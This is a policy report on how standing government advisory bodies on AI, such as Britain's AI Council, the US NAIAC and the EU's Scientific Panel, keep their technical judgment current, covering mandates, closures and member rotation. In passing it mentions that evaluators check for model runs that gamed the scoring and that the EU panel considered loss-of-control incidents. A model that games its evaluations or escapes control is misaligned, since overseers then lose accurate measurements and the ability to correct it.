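# How standing government advisory bodies keep technical judgment current on fast-moving AI

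## What standing advisory bodies are, and why AI outpaces them

A standing advisory body is a council, panel or committee of outside experts that advises a government on an ongoing basis rather than for a single report. Members usually serve fixed terms and meet a few times a year while keeping their jobs in universities, companies or charities. A small secretariat of officials prepares their papers, agenda and drafts. A charter (in Britain, "terms of reference") sets the body's task, size, powers and end date. Governments use such bodies for subjects such as food and road safety, and several now have one for artificial intelligence. Britain set up its AI Council in 2019, the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) first met in 2022, and the European Union appointed a panel of 60 experts in June 2026.

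The arrangement works if an expert's knowledge stays current for as long as it takes to ask for it, write it down and act on it. That is doubtful for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### What counts as one

The UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) defines a committee as a body that gives independent scientific advice to the department that sponsors it and points out issues within its remit that may cause concern later. Members sit as individuals with a duty to the public interest. The committee should not represent outside interests, even if a member was appointed for their experience of one.

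A one-off commission has much the same kind of members as a standing body but a shorter life. The computer scientist Wendy Hall co-chaired the British government's AI Review of October 2017, according to her talk for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2022). Once a commission publishes such a review, its members have no duty to correct it. Hall later joined the AI Council, which had a continuing brief.

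Members of a stakeholder forum represent particular interests. The attendee list for the UK government's *AI Energy Council* names only organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the energy regulator Ofgem. The EU set up an expert panel and a stakeholder forum on the same day. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes an independent Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum drawn from industry, civil society and academia. The forum has 174 members, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026).

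In practice, advisory bodies blur this distinction. Members of the UK's AI Council sat in a personal capacity, but its terms of reference also required them to work on public perception and raise the profile of a government AI programme. The *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency that hosts the committee, allows two kinds of member: people who serve for their own expertise, and "Representatives" who serve on behalf of specific interests.

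An in-house technical institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government unit whose employees test and study AI models. They do this full time, but they work for ministers. Outside advisers are freer to tell ministers that the institute is wrong, but they have no laboratory for checking its work.

Unlike a regulator, an advisory body cannot compel companies to act. In the EU, that power over general-purpose models lies with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can send the office a qualified alert, a formal warning of systemic risk. It cannot order a company to do anything, and neither can NAIAC, which under its charter functions "solely as an advisory body".

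### One year in the life

Under its terms, the British AI Council agreed its priorities each year with advice from the Office for AI, the government unit that also supplied its secretariat. Members met quarterly for half a day. Between meetings, working groups led by members did the drafting. These groups could bring in outsiders, and they kept officials informed of likely findings. The relevant department had to reply to any recommendation at the next Council meeting, about three months later. Each member's total commitment under the terms was about two days a quarter, or eight days a year.

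The 2021 cycle roughly followed that plan. The Council presented its AI Roadmap in January. In March, the Secretary of State told members that a National AI Strategy would follow that year and that they would play a leading role in informing it, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2021). An official thanked them for their evidence at the September meeting, according to later minutes (AI Council, 2021). The government published the strategy that month, eight months after the roadmap, which is quick by government standards.

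On 27 September 2022, fifteen members of the AI Council met online for two hours. The minutes (AI Council, 2022) list five items of business: the new government's priorities, its proposals for regulating AI, a report on regulators' capacity, progress on the national strategy, and research funding. An official or invited guest opened each item, and none of the items concerned large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. The members agreed to write a note on where the strategy should go next.

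OpenAI released ChatGPT nine weeks later. The Council reacted quickly for a committee, and in December it drafted a memo, the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), which urged the government to build national capability in the technology. A subgroup then consulted its networks and produced a fuller briefing, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), dated April. According to the minutes of the AI Council (2023), officials described a new Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million at the Council's meeting on 26 April, and members offered their support. The minutes do not link the money to the memo. The detailed advice came late, in the same month as the government's own plan.

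Other bodies meet at similar intervals. The Irish government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council* lists seven sets of minutes from February 2024 to September 2025, with meetings eleven to eighteen weeks apart. Canada's Advisory Council on AI met by video in June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Meeting summaries* lists two topics for that meeting, both presentations by officials. NAIAC's charter requires only two meetings a year and a report at least every three years, with an estimated budget of $750,000 and the equivalent of two full-time staff. The UK government asked the unpaid members of a 2025 panel on responsible AI for only one to two hours a month.

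### Three ways the judgment ages

The test for an advisory body is whether it can keep up with how fast AI changes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

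At that pace, advisers' judgment becomes outdated because they stop doing hands-on work, companies hold the evidence, and a report takes longer to write than a model generation lasts.

The loss of hands-on experience is the easiest to overlook. Governments appoint people for what they have already done; NAIAC's charter asks for members who are "eminent in their fields". But much of what anyone knows about a current model comes from running it. METR's staff need at least one to two weeks to measure one model. They set up access, try the model on a small set of tasks, choose the software that gives it tools, run it six times on every task in a larger set, and check by hand for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Someone who last did this work three years ago will still understand the method but is much less likely to know where today's models fail.

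Even people who assess AI capabilities for a living misjudge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits forecasts that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made on 14 January about METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. The best model then stood at about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By 5 March a newer model was estimated at about twelve hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the number literally, but she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". An adviser on the AI Council's schedule would have worked about one day in those seven weeks. Advisers do not need to forecast time horizons, and a sense of which risks matter ages more slowly than a benchmark score. But they do need to know roughly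 what models can do, and in 2026 even that rough knowledge could go out of date within a quarter.

Access is another obstacle. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or nearly 140 working days on one question at one company, and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. The British AI Council, with the 19 members on its final published list, had about 150 member-days a year for all its work. METR also could not share everything it learned. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions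 leave an outside committee with conclusions it cannot check.

The gap matters for judgments of risk as well as speed. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw a private version of the company's report. They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A committee with only the public version would have had a far weaker basis for that second finding. The UK code tells secretariats to identify relevant information "held by the sponsors", meaning the departments, but on frontier AI the departments often do not hold it.

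The last problem is that new models can come out faster than advisory bodies produce advice. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, while the AI Council needed four months to get from a memo to a briefing, even though it was moving quickly. NAIAC first convened in May 2022 with 26 members, and its first-year report, NAIAC (2023), came out after ChatGPT's release.

Setting up an advisory body can take longer than writing a report. The European Commission opened recruitment for its AI Scientific Panel on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). More than 1,000 people applied for the 60 seats, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), and the Commission announced its choices on 1 June 2026. Between those dates, METR added models to its public log, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on twelve days. The log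 lists a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

A committee cannot fully solve the problem by writing faster, because the measurements lag too. The same log listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that METR had not yet measured. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure. These measurement problems do the most damage to advice that rests on a claim about what models cannot do, and the least to advice about institutions, such as who should test models and with what powers.

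### Fresh knowledge and memory

A committee can stay current by regularly replacing members with people straight from the work, but it can then lose the memory that good advice also depends on. Under the UK code, a committee should have a way to review its old advice in the light of new findings, and its reports should state what new information would prompt a review. That is hard to do without someone who remembers the reasons for the old advice. The minutes are of limited help because the code recommends that they not attribute views to individuals, so knowledge of who doubted what, and why, stays largely with the members. They also hold most of the knowledge of which officials act on a recommendation and which earlier warnings came to nothing.

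A committee needs both current technical knowledge and institutional memory from a limited number of seats. People fresh from a frontier laboratory tend to know the models best and government least, and they have the most serious conflicts of interest. People who have served for five years know the committee's history but may not have trained or tested a model in that time. Long terms preserve institutional memory, but AI changes a great deal during them. By Cotra's account, METR's time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which works out to about a thirtyfold rise over one three-year term.

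In 2023 the UK government chose a more flexible arrangement. It let the AI Council lapse as members' terms ended and invited them to join a wider pool of advisers whom officials could consult ad hoc. The minutes of the AI Council (2023) for its last meeting set out this plan, and the government's *AI Council* (2023) announcement presented the pool as a complement to the new Taskforce. Officials could still consult the former members, but no committee remained to revisit the December 2022 memo and check what it had got wrong.

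The EU's panel has a milder version of the problem. The European Commission appointed all 60 experts together for renewable 24-month terms, so unless it varies the renewals, every term will end at about the same time in 2028. NAIAC's charter provides for staggered terms by letting the Commerce Secretary appoint some members for one or two years instead of the usual three, so that only part of the membership changes at once. Staggering preserves little if the committee does not meet, however, and NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated in July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings.

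The table lists the main bodies. The US figure for first appointments comes from NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, and the British list comes from the UK government's *AI Council* page. A dash marks a detail missing from the cited government page.

| Body | Country | Years | Size | How members are chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
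| AI Council | United Kingdom | 2019–2023 | 19 on the final published list | Secretaries of State invited the chair, then invited members jointly with the chair | UK government; AI Council |
| National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) | United States | First met 2022; no meetings scheduled as of July 2026 | 27 first appointed; charter allows 9 to 35 | Commerce Secretary appoints, after considering outside recommendations | NIST; NIST |
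| AI Act Scientific Panel | European Union | 2026– | 60 | Commission selects from an open call, with limits per nationality and attention to gender balance | European Commission |
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | Canada | Published summaries cover meetings since November 2021 | – | – | Government of Canada |
| AI Advisory Council | Ireland | Meeting by February 2024 | – | – | Irish government |

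## Writing a mandate that lets the body last

Ministers set up the British AI Council and could close it whenever they liked. Congress created the American NAIAC by law, and that law is still in force. By July 2026 the Council had been gone for three years, and NAIAC had apparently not met for almost eighteen months. A strong legal basis seems to keep a body in existence without ensuring that it stays active.

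Whether the body keeps working depends more on the rest of its charter: when the body ends, who picks its topics, whether it can publish, and whether the government has to reply.

### Legal basis and end date

A ministerial decision is the quickest way to create a body, but it also makes the body easy to end. The UK government ended the AI Council by letting its members' terms of up to three years run out, without having to abolish it.

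An American executive order gives a little more protection. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs the outside committees that advise the federal government. Under it, a committee normally ends after two years unless the government renews it, according to The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order* (2025). President Trump renewed 22 committees in one order, the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, which took effect on 30 September 2025 and runs for two years. All 22 were created by executive order or presidential proclamation. One is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which therefore needs a president to renew it every two years.

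NAIAC's absence from that list does not mean it was terminated, because it does not need renewing in this way. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* orders the Commerce Secretary to establish the committee and exempts it from FACA's automatic expiry, so only Congress can remove the duty. The committee's charter does expire four years after its filing in September 2024, so the Commerce Department will have to renew it in 2028.

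The statute sets no penalty for lateness, though. It called for a first report by 1 January 2022, but the committee did not meet until May 2022 and published its first-year report in May 2023.

A statute doesn't protect the members either. NAIAC's members serve "at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce", according to its charter from NIST. Staggered terms preserve institutional memory only if the government lets members finish them. Congress created the National Science Board, which oversees the main US funder of basic research, in 1950, and its members serve staggered six-year terms. In April 2026 the Trump administration fired all 22 of them, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

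A rule requiring balanced membership at least gives outsiders grounds to sue. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and chose replacements. The following March a federal judge temporarily blocked the new appointments, ruling that they probably broke a legal requirement for such panels to be fairly balanced in expertise and viewpoint, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

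### Topics, publication and replies

NAIAC's statute lists thirteen subjects. One is the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. That is broad enough to cover nearly anything about frontier models, which was far-sighted for a law written in 2020. But the same law requires a subcommittee on law enforcement and specifies its topics, starting with bias and facial recognition. A long list of subjects can fill the agenda with concerns from the year it was written.

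Control of meetings and agendas probably matters more than the list. A NIST employee, the Designated Federal Officer, calls or approves every NAIAC meeting, writes and approves the agenda, and can adjourn the meeting if they think the public interest requires it. The AI Council had somewhat more freedom, since its members agreed their own priorities each year with advice from officials. Neither arrangement gives members a clear right to meet and raise a topic that officials would rather avoid. A charter could add that right in one sentence, letting the chair or a set number of members call a meeting and add an agenda item.

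The American body is well ahead on publication. The Commerce Secretary delivers its reports to the president and ten committees of Congress, so they reach readers outside the department that runs it. FACA also requires open meetings, and the public can inspect the committee's records, except those exempt under freedom-of-information law.

The AI Council published its roadmap and its minutes, but it also advised in private. Wendy Hall, a former member, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that the Council had written to a minister about large language models, but "it was not a public letter, so I cannot tell you what we said" (*Large language models*, transcript, 2023). A Council memo on the subject from December 2022 is now public, but it is unclear whether that is the letter she meant. Private advice may well be franker, but it makes it very hard to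 establish later whether the advisers saw a problem coming.

The British terms required the department to answer a recommendation at the next Council meeting, while neither NAIAC's statute nor its charter requires anyone to answer at all. But the British rule depended on there being a next meeting. A stronger clause would require the department to publish an answer within a set number of weeks, even if the body had closed in the meantime.

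### NAIAC in 2026

By its own count, NAIAC held 26 public sessions and produced 18 recommendation papers in its first two years (NAIAC, 2024). Its last known meeting was held online on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump's second inauguration. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) allots one hour for it, nearly all for a report to the new administration. Members approved ten priorities, and the chair, Miriam Vogel, said she hoped they would start a dialogue with the president's AI staff, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025).

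The paperwork has continued since then. An April 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited nominations for the committee. That September, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, counted NAIAC among ten federal groups that oversee or advise on AI. In January 2026 a congressional committee was preparing to reauthorise the Act that created NAIAC, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NIST has also updated its page for the committee to tell prospective members that they may advise on the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025.

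But the same NIST page, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no meetings, and the members' names are available only by email. Four people joined in September 2024 for three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024), so on paper they serve until 2027. If the first members, appointed in 2022, had the usual three-year terms, those terms ended in 2025 unless the Secretary reappointed them.

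The body is best described as dormant. Its charter provides for at least two meetings a year, but only the federal officer can call them, and the members have no way to enforce the provision. Other statutory panels have been treated the same way. The National Institutes of Health did not convene its congressionally mandated Scientific Management Review Board in 2025, a year in which it cut thousands of research projects and centralised much of its administration, and no one has formally ended that board either. Meanwhile, the White House has its own AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

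### How bodies end

The AI Council had some warning. In March 2023 the government promised in its white paper on AI regulation to "review the role of the AI Council". On 21 June the chair told members that they were meeting as a group for the last time. A senior official set out the plan for a more flexible structure, and the members then discussed regulators' capabilities and AI safety research, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2023). The public notice followed on 7 July.

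The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a government unit that worked on how public bodies use data and algorithms. When the government created it in 2018, there was talk of giving it legal powers to scrutinise the public sector's algorithms, and a former senior official said staff had assumed it would get them. Instead the centre worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and in 2023 the government absorbed it fully into the science department. That September, the department disbanded the centre's eight-member outside board without an announcement, as The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said no one had spoken to him about it beforehand. He had also sat on the AI Council, so he lost two advisory seats in about three months.

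Australia's planned AI advisory body never started work. Ed Husic, then industry minister, announced it in 2024, and the federal budget included it in a A$21.6 million package. By February 2025 officials had cut 275 applicants to 12, who sent in their documents and heard nothing for six months. In August an official asked the office of the new minister, Tim Ayres, for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not proceed, but an adviser approved telling only the 12. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reconstructed these events from documents released under a Senate order. The process took 15 months and cost A$188,337.

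Officials had talking points ready in case the candidates asked why, citing the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and the need to consider how best to get expert advice. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because AI was moving just as fast when the government advertised the seats. In the meantime, the minister had changed and the government had moved away from the mandatory guardrails it once proposed. The simpler explanation seems to be that the government dropped a body designed for the old policy, though the documents do not prove it.

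The American terminations of 2025 were much larger in scale. An executive order of 19 February named several committees for closure and told agencies to identify more. By the end of September the administration had cut about 160 committees across the government, about 15% of the total, almost a third of them against the recommendation of the agency in charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 terminated in 2025 at science agencies alone, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The two counts cover different agencies and periods, so they cannot be added together. The health department closed 77, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year.

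One of the closed committees advised the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, and had turned to the responsible use of AI in about October 2024. On 25 February 2025, six days after the order, an email to its twenty members ended the committee and identified no fault in its work. One member, who asked not to be named, suspected that the committee's recommendations would have got in the way of a planned rewrite of the purchasing rules.

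Committees not created by statute were the obvious targets for closure. The American Institute of Physics notes that agency leaders can close those themselves, whereas committees created by Congress are hard to close. In his first term, Trump had already called for ending a third of the committees that no law required.

### The case for pools and institutes

Governments have an argument against standing bodies, and it is stronger if an expert's knowledge of frontier models goes out of date in months. A fixed list of people on three-year terms is then an odd way to get advice. With a pool of experts, an official who has a question about cyberattacks can call someone who tested a model's hacking ability last week. The British science department also wanted advice on many technologies besides AI, and said it could get a wider range of opinion "beyond a formal Board structure". The Australian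 government argued that its planned AI Safety Institute would let it test and monitor AI itself instead of relying solely on outsiders, and an in-house institute can measure things that a committee can't.

The White House more bluntly called the committees it closed "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", which was probably true of some. Carrie Wolinetz, a former National Institutes of Health official who criticises the cuts, agrees that governments should regularly check whether each committee is still worth its cost.

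In the best-known reply, Hall told the Lords that a pool was "a reasonable model", similar to how the government had consulted scientists about Covid. But she said it was very different from a group that officials get to know over a full term and then refresh. The government had told former Council members that they would be in the pool, but she had heard nothing about it since the summer. She wanted a new council, possibly with different people, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire" on its whole AI strategy.

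She had a stake in the matter, as she partly admitted, and she was speaking less than four months after the Council's last meeting, so the pool may have become active later. She also thought the government had become too absorbed in frontier AI and was neglecting skills and adoption. A council with her priorities might have lasted and still been slow to notice frontier risks.

Her point about the pool still holds, for a reason she did not quite state. Members of a pool speak when an official calls them, so the official must already know that there is a question. At the AI Council's last meeting, members asked for the new structure to provide critical challenge and support horizon scanning, the organised search for developments that may matter later. Both depend on experts being able to raise issues nobody asked about. Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on several US committees, recalls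 one that advised the Department of Energy against investing in supercomputers, and the department's leaders reluctantly agreed. He attributed the committee's frankness to its independence.

Pools also make it easier to manipulate who is selected. The CDEI's board members came through the standard public appointments process, but the experts in its pool did not, according to The Record. In a more serious US case outside AI, the energy secretary privately picked five researchers in April 2025 who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change, and asked them to review the science. They met in secret, outside FACA's rules, and in January 2026 a court ruled for the groups that had sued over the arrangement.

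A government can combine a standing body with a pool of outside specialists. NAIAC's charter lets the director of NIST appoint specialists to help the committee on particular issues, though they neither vote nor take part in its deliberations. On paper, this offers the fresh knowledge that governments want while keeping a group that can offer advice without being asked, but it only works if the committee meets.

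### What goes missing at closure

Even an advisory body's written record, the easiest part to save, decays. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists 33 of the committee's publications, but it sends readers to copies outside NIST's site, captured the day after the inauguration. One, on AI and American workers, is not online. For unlisted papers, such as agendas and minutes, NIST gives an email address. NAIAC is only dormant, so a body that closes outright could easily fare worse. A charter could require the secretariat to deposit each paper with a national archive as soon as the paper is finished.

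Members of an advisory body can lose touch with government within months after it stops meeting. Four months after the AI Council's last meeting, Hall was getting most of her news about government AI policy from the press. She had helped shape the national AI strategy but could no longer say whether the government had a functioning one. She believed she was still the government's AI skills champion, but no one had told her either way.

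Lost follow-up is harder to see because it is work that never gets done. In the clearest case, the US government closed a committee on hospital infection control while it was working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus. Interim guidance exists, but a former member, Hilary Babcock, says doctors are not getting updates. Advice about AI would become outdated in the same way, and probably sooner.

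The US Commerce Department, which is also responsible for NAIAC, ended its scientific committee on the census in March 2025. The members then set up an independent version and published agreed recommendations. They kept their expertise and much of their shared memory, but no longer had any right to the department's papers or attention.

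## Choosing members and rotating them

Most governments fill advisory seats by a minister's invitation or through an open call. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary invites NAIAC's members and can reappoint them for a second consecutive term, according to ExecutiveGov. The president chooses the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in much the same way.

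Appointing members by invitation is quick, but it favours people the minister has already heard of, who tend to be senior. The four who joined NAIAC in September 2024 were the chief strategy officer of the company Arcadia, the chief operating officer of Arizona State University, an executive vice-president of Heartland Forward and a former president of the Markle Foundation. People with careers like these know how large institutions buy and run technology, and that knowledge stays useful for years. But their job titles don't suggest that any of them regularly tests current models.

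An open call can reach people no minister has heard of, but it takes time. According to the European Commission, applications for the AI Act Scientific Panel closed on 14 September 2025. The Commission announced its choices eight and a half months later.

### Whom a member speaks for

A body also needs a rule on whom its members represent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members of the Scientific Panel to serve in a personal capacity and bars them from delegating their responsibilities. The EU's Advisory Forum instead has representative seats. In November 2026 its members elected one co-chair from an advocacy group to represent non-commercial views and another from a Portuguese AI analytics company to represent commercial ones, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

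In the United States, a member's role on a committee affects their legal status. Members of the Energy Department's fusion advisory committee serve as experts in specific fields, so they must become "special government employees" whenever they work on committee business, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Past FESAC Members*.

Representative seats and personal appointments each have a drawback for keeping advice current. An organisation with a representative seat could send whichever colleague knows the newest models best, but that colleague would also bring the organisation's interests. A personal appointee is freer to disagree with everyone but can offer only their own knowledge. A panel member in Brussels who has stopped doing technical work, for example, cannot send a doctoral student who still does it instead.

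The EU's nationality rules make it easy to mistake members of its Scientific Panel for national representatives. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, congratulated ten of its affiliates on joining the panel and described each one as "representing" a country, although all of them serve in a personal capacity.

### The EU panel's 60 seats

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects. Applicants also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

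- evaluating what general-purpose models can do
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- misuse, including biological and chemical risks
- AI-enabled cyberattacks
- the security of AI companies themselves
- risks that emerge from models' own behaviour
- measuring the computing power used in training

The list has stayed relevant so far. It included recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and loss of control, and in October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on both subjects.

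The call's seniority requirement was also fairly loose, since a good engineer without a doctorate could qualify through "equivalent experience". But the call did less to ensure that experience was recent. The regulation requires "up-to-date" expertise without defining it, and applicants did not have to state when they had last trained or tested a model. The Commission would have learned more about their hands-on experience from that answer than from most of a four-page CV.

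The independence rule, however, keeps out the people who see the newest models first. Nobody could apply while working for an AI provider or under contract to one, and members must avoid such ties throughout their term. According to the European Commission, most of the chosen experts work in universities, and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

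The Commission must also appoint one to three nationals of each of the 27 member states and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area. The minimum applies only if a country has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the necessary expertise. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must come from those 30 countries. If every country had a qualified applicant, the minimum alone would determine the nationality of half the members. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

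By a count of the Commission's published list, 49 members are nationals of those countries and 11 come from elsewhere, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States. Every member state has at least one expert, and 14 have exactly one. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three, the maximum. Norway and Iceland have one each, and Liechtenstein has none.

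The Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats open to outsiders, which suggests that it might have chosen more outsiders if the rules had allowed it. But with more than 1,000 applicants, it had many qualified people to choose from, so the quotas may have reduced expertise only slightly. The effect is hard to judge without knowing whom the Commission turned down.

The quotas are based on members' nationality, not where they work. ELLIS lists an Egyptian and a Ukrainian researcher who both work in Tübingen, Germany, but take up two of the twelve outside seats. An Italian at Oxford and a Spaniard at Cambridge count towards the European share. Nationality is a poor measure if the aim is to build up expertise in European institutions, but it is probably the right one if the aim is for 27 governments to accept the panel's advice.

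A panel of 60 is too large to write anything together, so officials select again for each task. After consulting the chair, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Members get paid only for these roles, and only when the AI Office has requested the task. The panel therefore works rather like the pool of experts that replaced Britain's AI Council, in that officials draw small teams from a long list, but panel members can also start work on their own initiative.

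### How fast a body renews itself

An advisory body with 24 seats and staggered three-year terms, a third of them ending each year, replaces eight members a year if no one is renewed. Just after the annual change, eight members have served no time, eight have served one year and eight have served two, so the average time served is one year. That average rises to two years just before the next change, and over the whole year it is 1.5 years, or half a term.

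Renewals slow this down. Let *N* be the number of seats, *T* the length of a term in years, and *r* the share of members who get a second term. Assume that nobody serves a third term or leaves early, and that the body appoints *n* new people every year. At any time it then has *nT* members in their first term and *rnT* in their second. Together they fill all the seats:

N = nT(1 + r), so n = N / (T(1 + r))

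First-term members have served *T*/2 years on average. Second-term members have served a full term plus half of another, or 3*T*/2. The average across the whole body is

(nT × T/2 + rnT × 3T/2) / (nT(1 + r)) = T(1 + 3r) / (2(1 + r))

If members serve three-year terms and half are renewed for a second, the average stay is 4.5 years. A 24-seat body then takes in about 5.3 new people a year (24 ÷ 4.5), and its current members have served 2.5 years on average. That is slightly more than half the average stay because people who stay longer fill more of the seats at any given time.

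| Term | Share renewed once | New members a year (24 seats) | Average service so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | None | 8 | 1.5 years |
| 3 years | Half | 5.3 | 2.5 years |
| 3 years | All | 4 | 3 years |
| 2 years | None | 12 | 1 year |
| 2 years | Half | 8 | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | All | 6 | 2 years |

On a 24-member body, two-year terms with half the members renewed once bring in eight new people a year, the same as three-year terms with no renewals. The two-year terms leave the body with slightly more experience, with a third of its members in a second term, and let the government replace someone sooner if their knowledge is out of date. For AI they seem the better choice, though each renewal also gives a minister a chance to drop a critic.

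The faster the subject moves, the more outdated a long-serving member's knowledge can become. At their 2019–2025 pace, METR's time horizons would grow between five- and sixfold in 1.5 years, and about seventeenfold in 2.5. So the average member of the body that renews half its people would have joined 2.5 years ago, when models could handle tasks about one-seventeenth as long as they can now. This comparison overstates how outdated a member's knowledge is if they still test models in their day job, and understates it if they had stopped before joining.

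### When all the terms end together

A body that appoints everyone on the same day has the same average length of service over a full term as one with staggered terms, but its members are all new at the same time and gain experience together. With 24 seats and three-year terms, it would replace nobody for three years and then as many as 24 people at once.

All 60 members of the EU panel started together, so in mid-2028 they will all have served two years. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, almost a quarter of the way through its term, and was still working out the scope of its first projects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had done some useful work by then, including supplying questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. But a 24-seat body with staggered three-year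 terms would replace only eight members a year, so the other 16 would already have known the officials and the procedures.

Members' terms are unlikely to become staggered on their own, because anyone who replaces a dismissed member serves only the rest of that member's term. The reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat expires when the panel's term ends, as do the terms of the chair and vice-chair.

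The timetable for the next panel is already tight. The first recruitment took 350 days from the opening of the call to the appointments. At that speed, the Commission would have to open the next call by mid-June 2027, less than seven months after the panel's first in-person meeting, to have new members in place on 1 June 2028. Under the 2025 call, members stay until the end of their term "or until replaced", which might cover a short gap, but the regulation has no such wording.

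Renewing members is the Commission's main way of keeping experience on the panel. If it renewed half the members in 2028, the panel would have 30 newcomers and 30 people with two years' experience. If it then allowed each member only one renewal and again kept half of those eligible, the 30 veterans would leave in 2030 along with 15 of the others, and 45 of the 60 members would be new. Renewing half the panel in 2028 would therefore reduce turnover that year but increase it in 2030. The regulation limits the chair and vice-chair to one renewal but sets no limit for ordinary members, so the Commission could avoid this by keeping some of them for a third term.

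Lawmakers usually prevent all terms from expiring at once by giving the first members unequal terms. For the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, the U.S. Code gave the five original members terms of one, two, three, four and five years, and every later member a term of five. The eCFR's *Term of office*, a federal regulation for another board, sets initial terms of two, three or four years "to assure continuity". The Commission could have appointed 30 experts for one year and 30 for two, but its own regulation fixes the term at two years. The regulation does not set the length of a renewal, so the Commission could arguably renew some members for only one year in 2028, though amending the regulation would be simpler.

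Replacing all 60 members at once is risky because the panel would start again with newcomers, but it has some advantages. The Commission can balance nationality, gender and expertise much more easily across 60 seats than across five. Sixteen countries have only one expert on the panel, so replacing one of those people separately would mean looking for a qualified compatriot. A single call also lets officials rewrite the whole list of expertise. And if the Commission replaced half the panel each year with a process as slow as the first one, it would be recruiting almost constantly. These advantages don't reduce the risk, and they are mostly reasons for a faster process and looser quotas.

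### JASON

JASON is a group of American scientists that has advised the government since 1960, mostly on defence, and that reported on AI in 2017. It chooses its own members. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) reports that the founders listed the best people they wanted to work with and invited them to Washington, and that about 80% joined. All were high-level physicists and friends of the founders, and seven later won Nobel Prizes.

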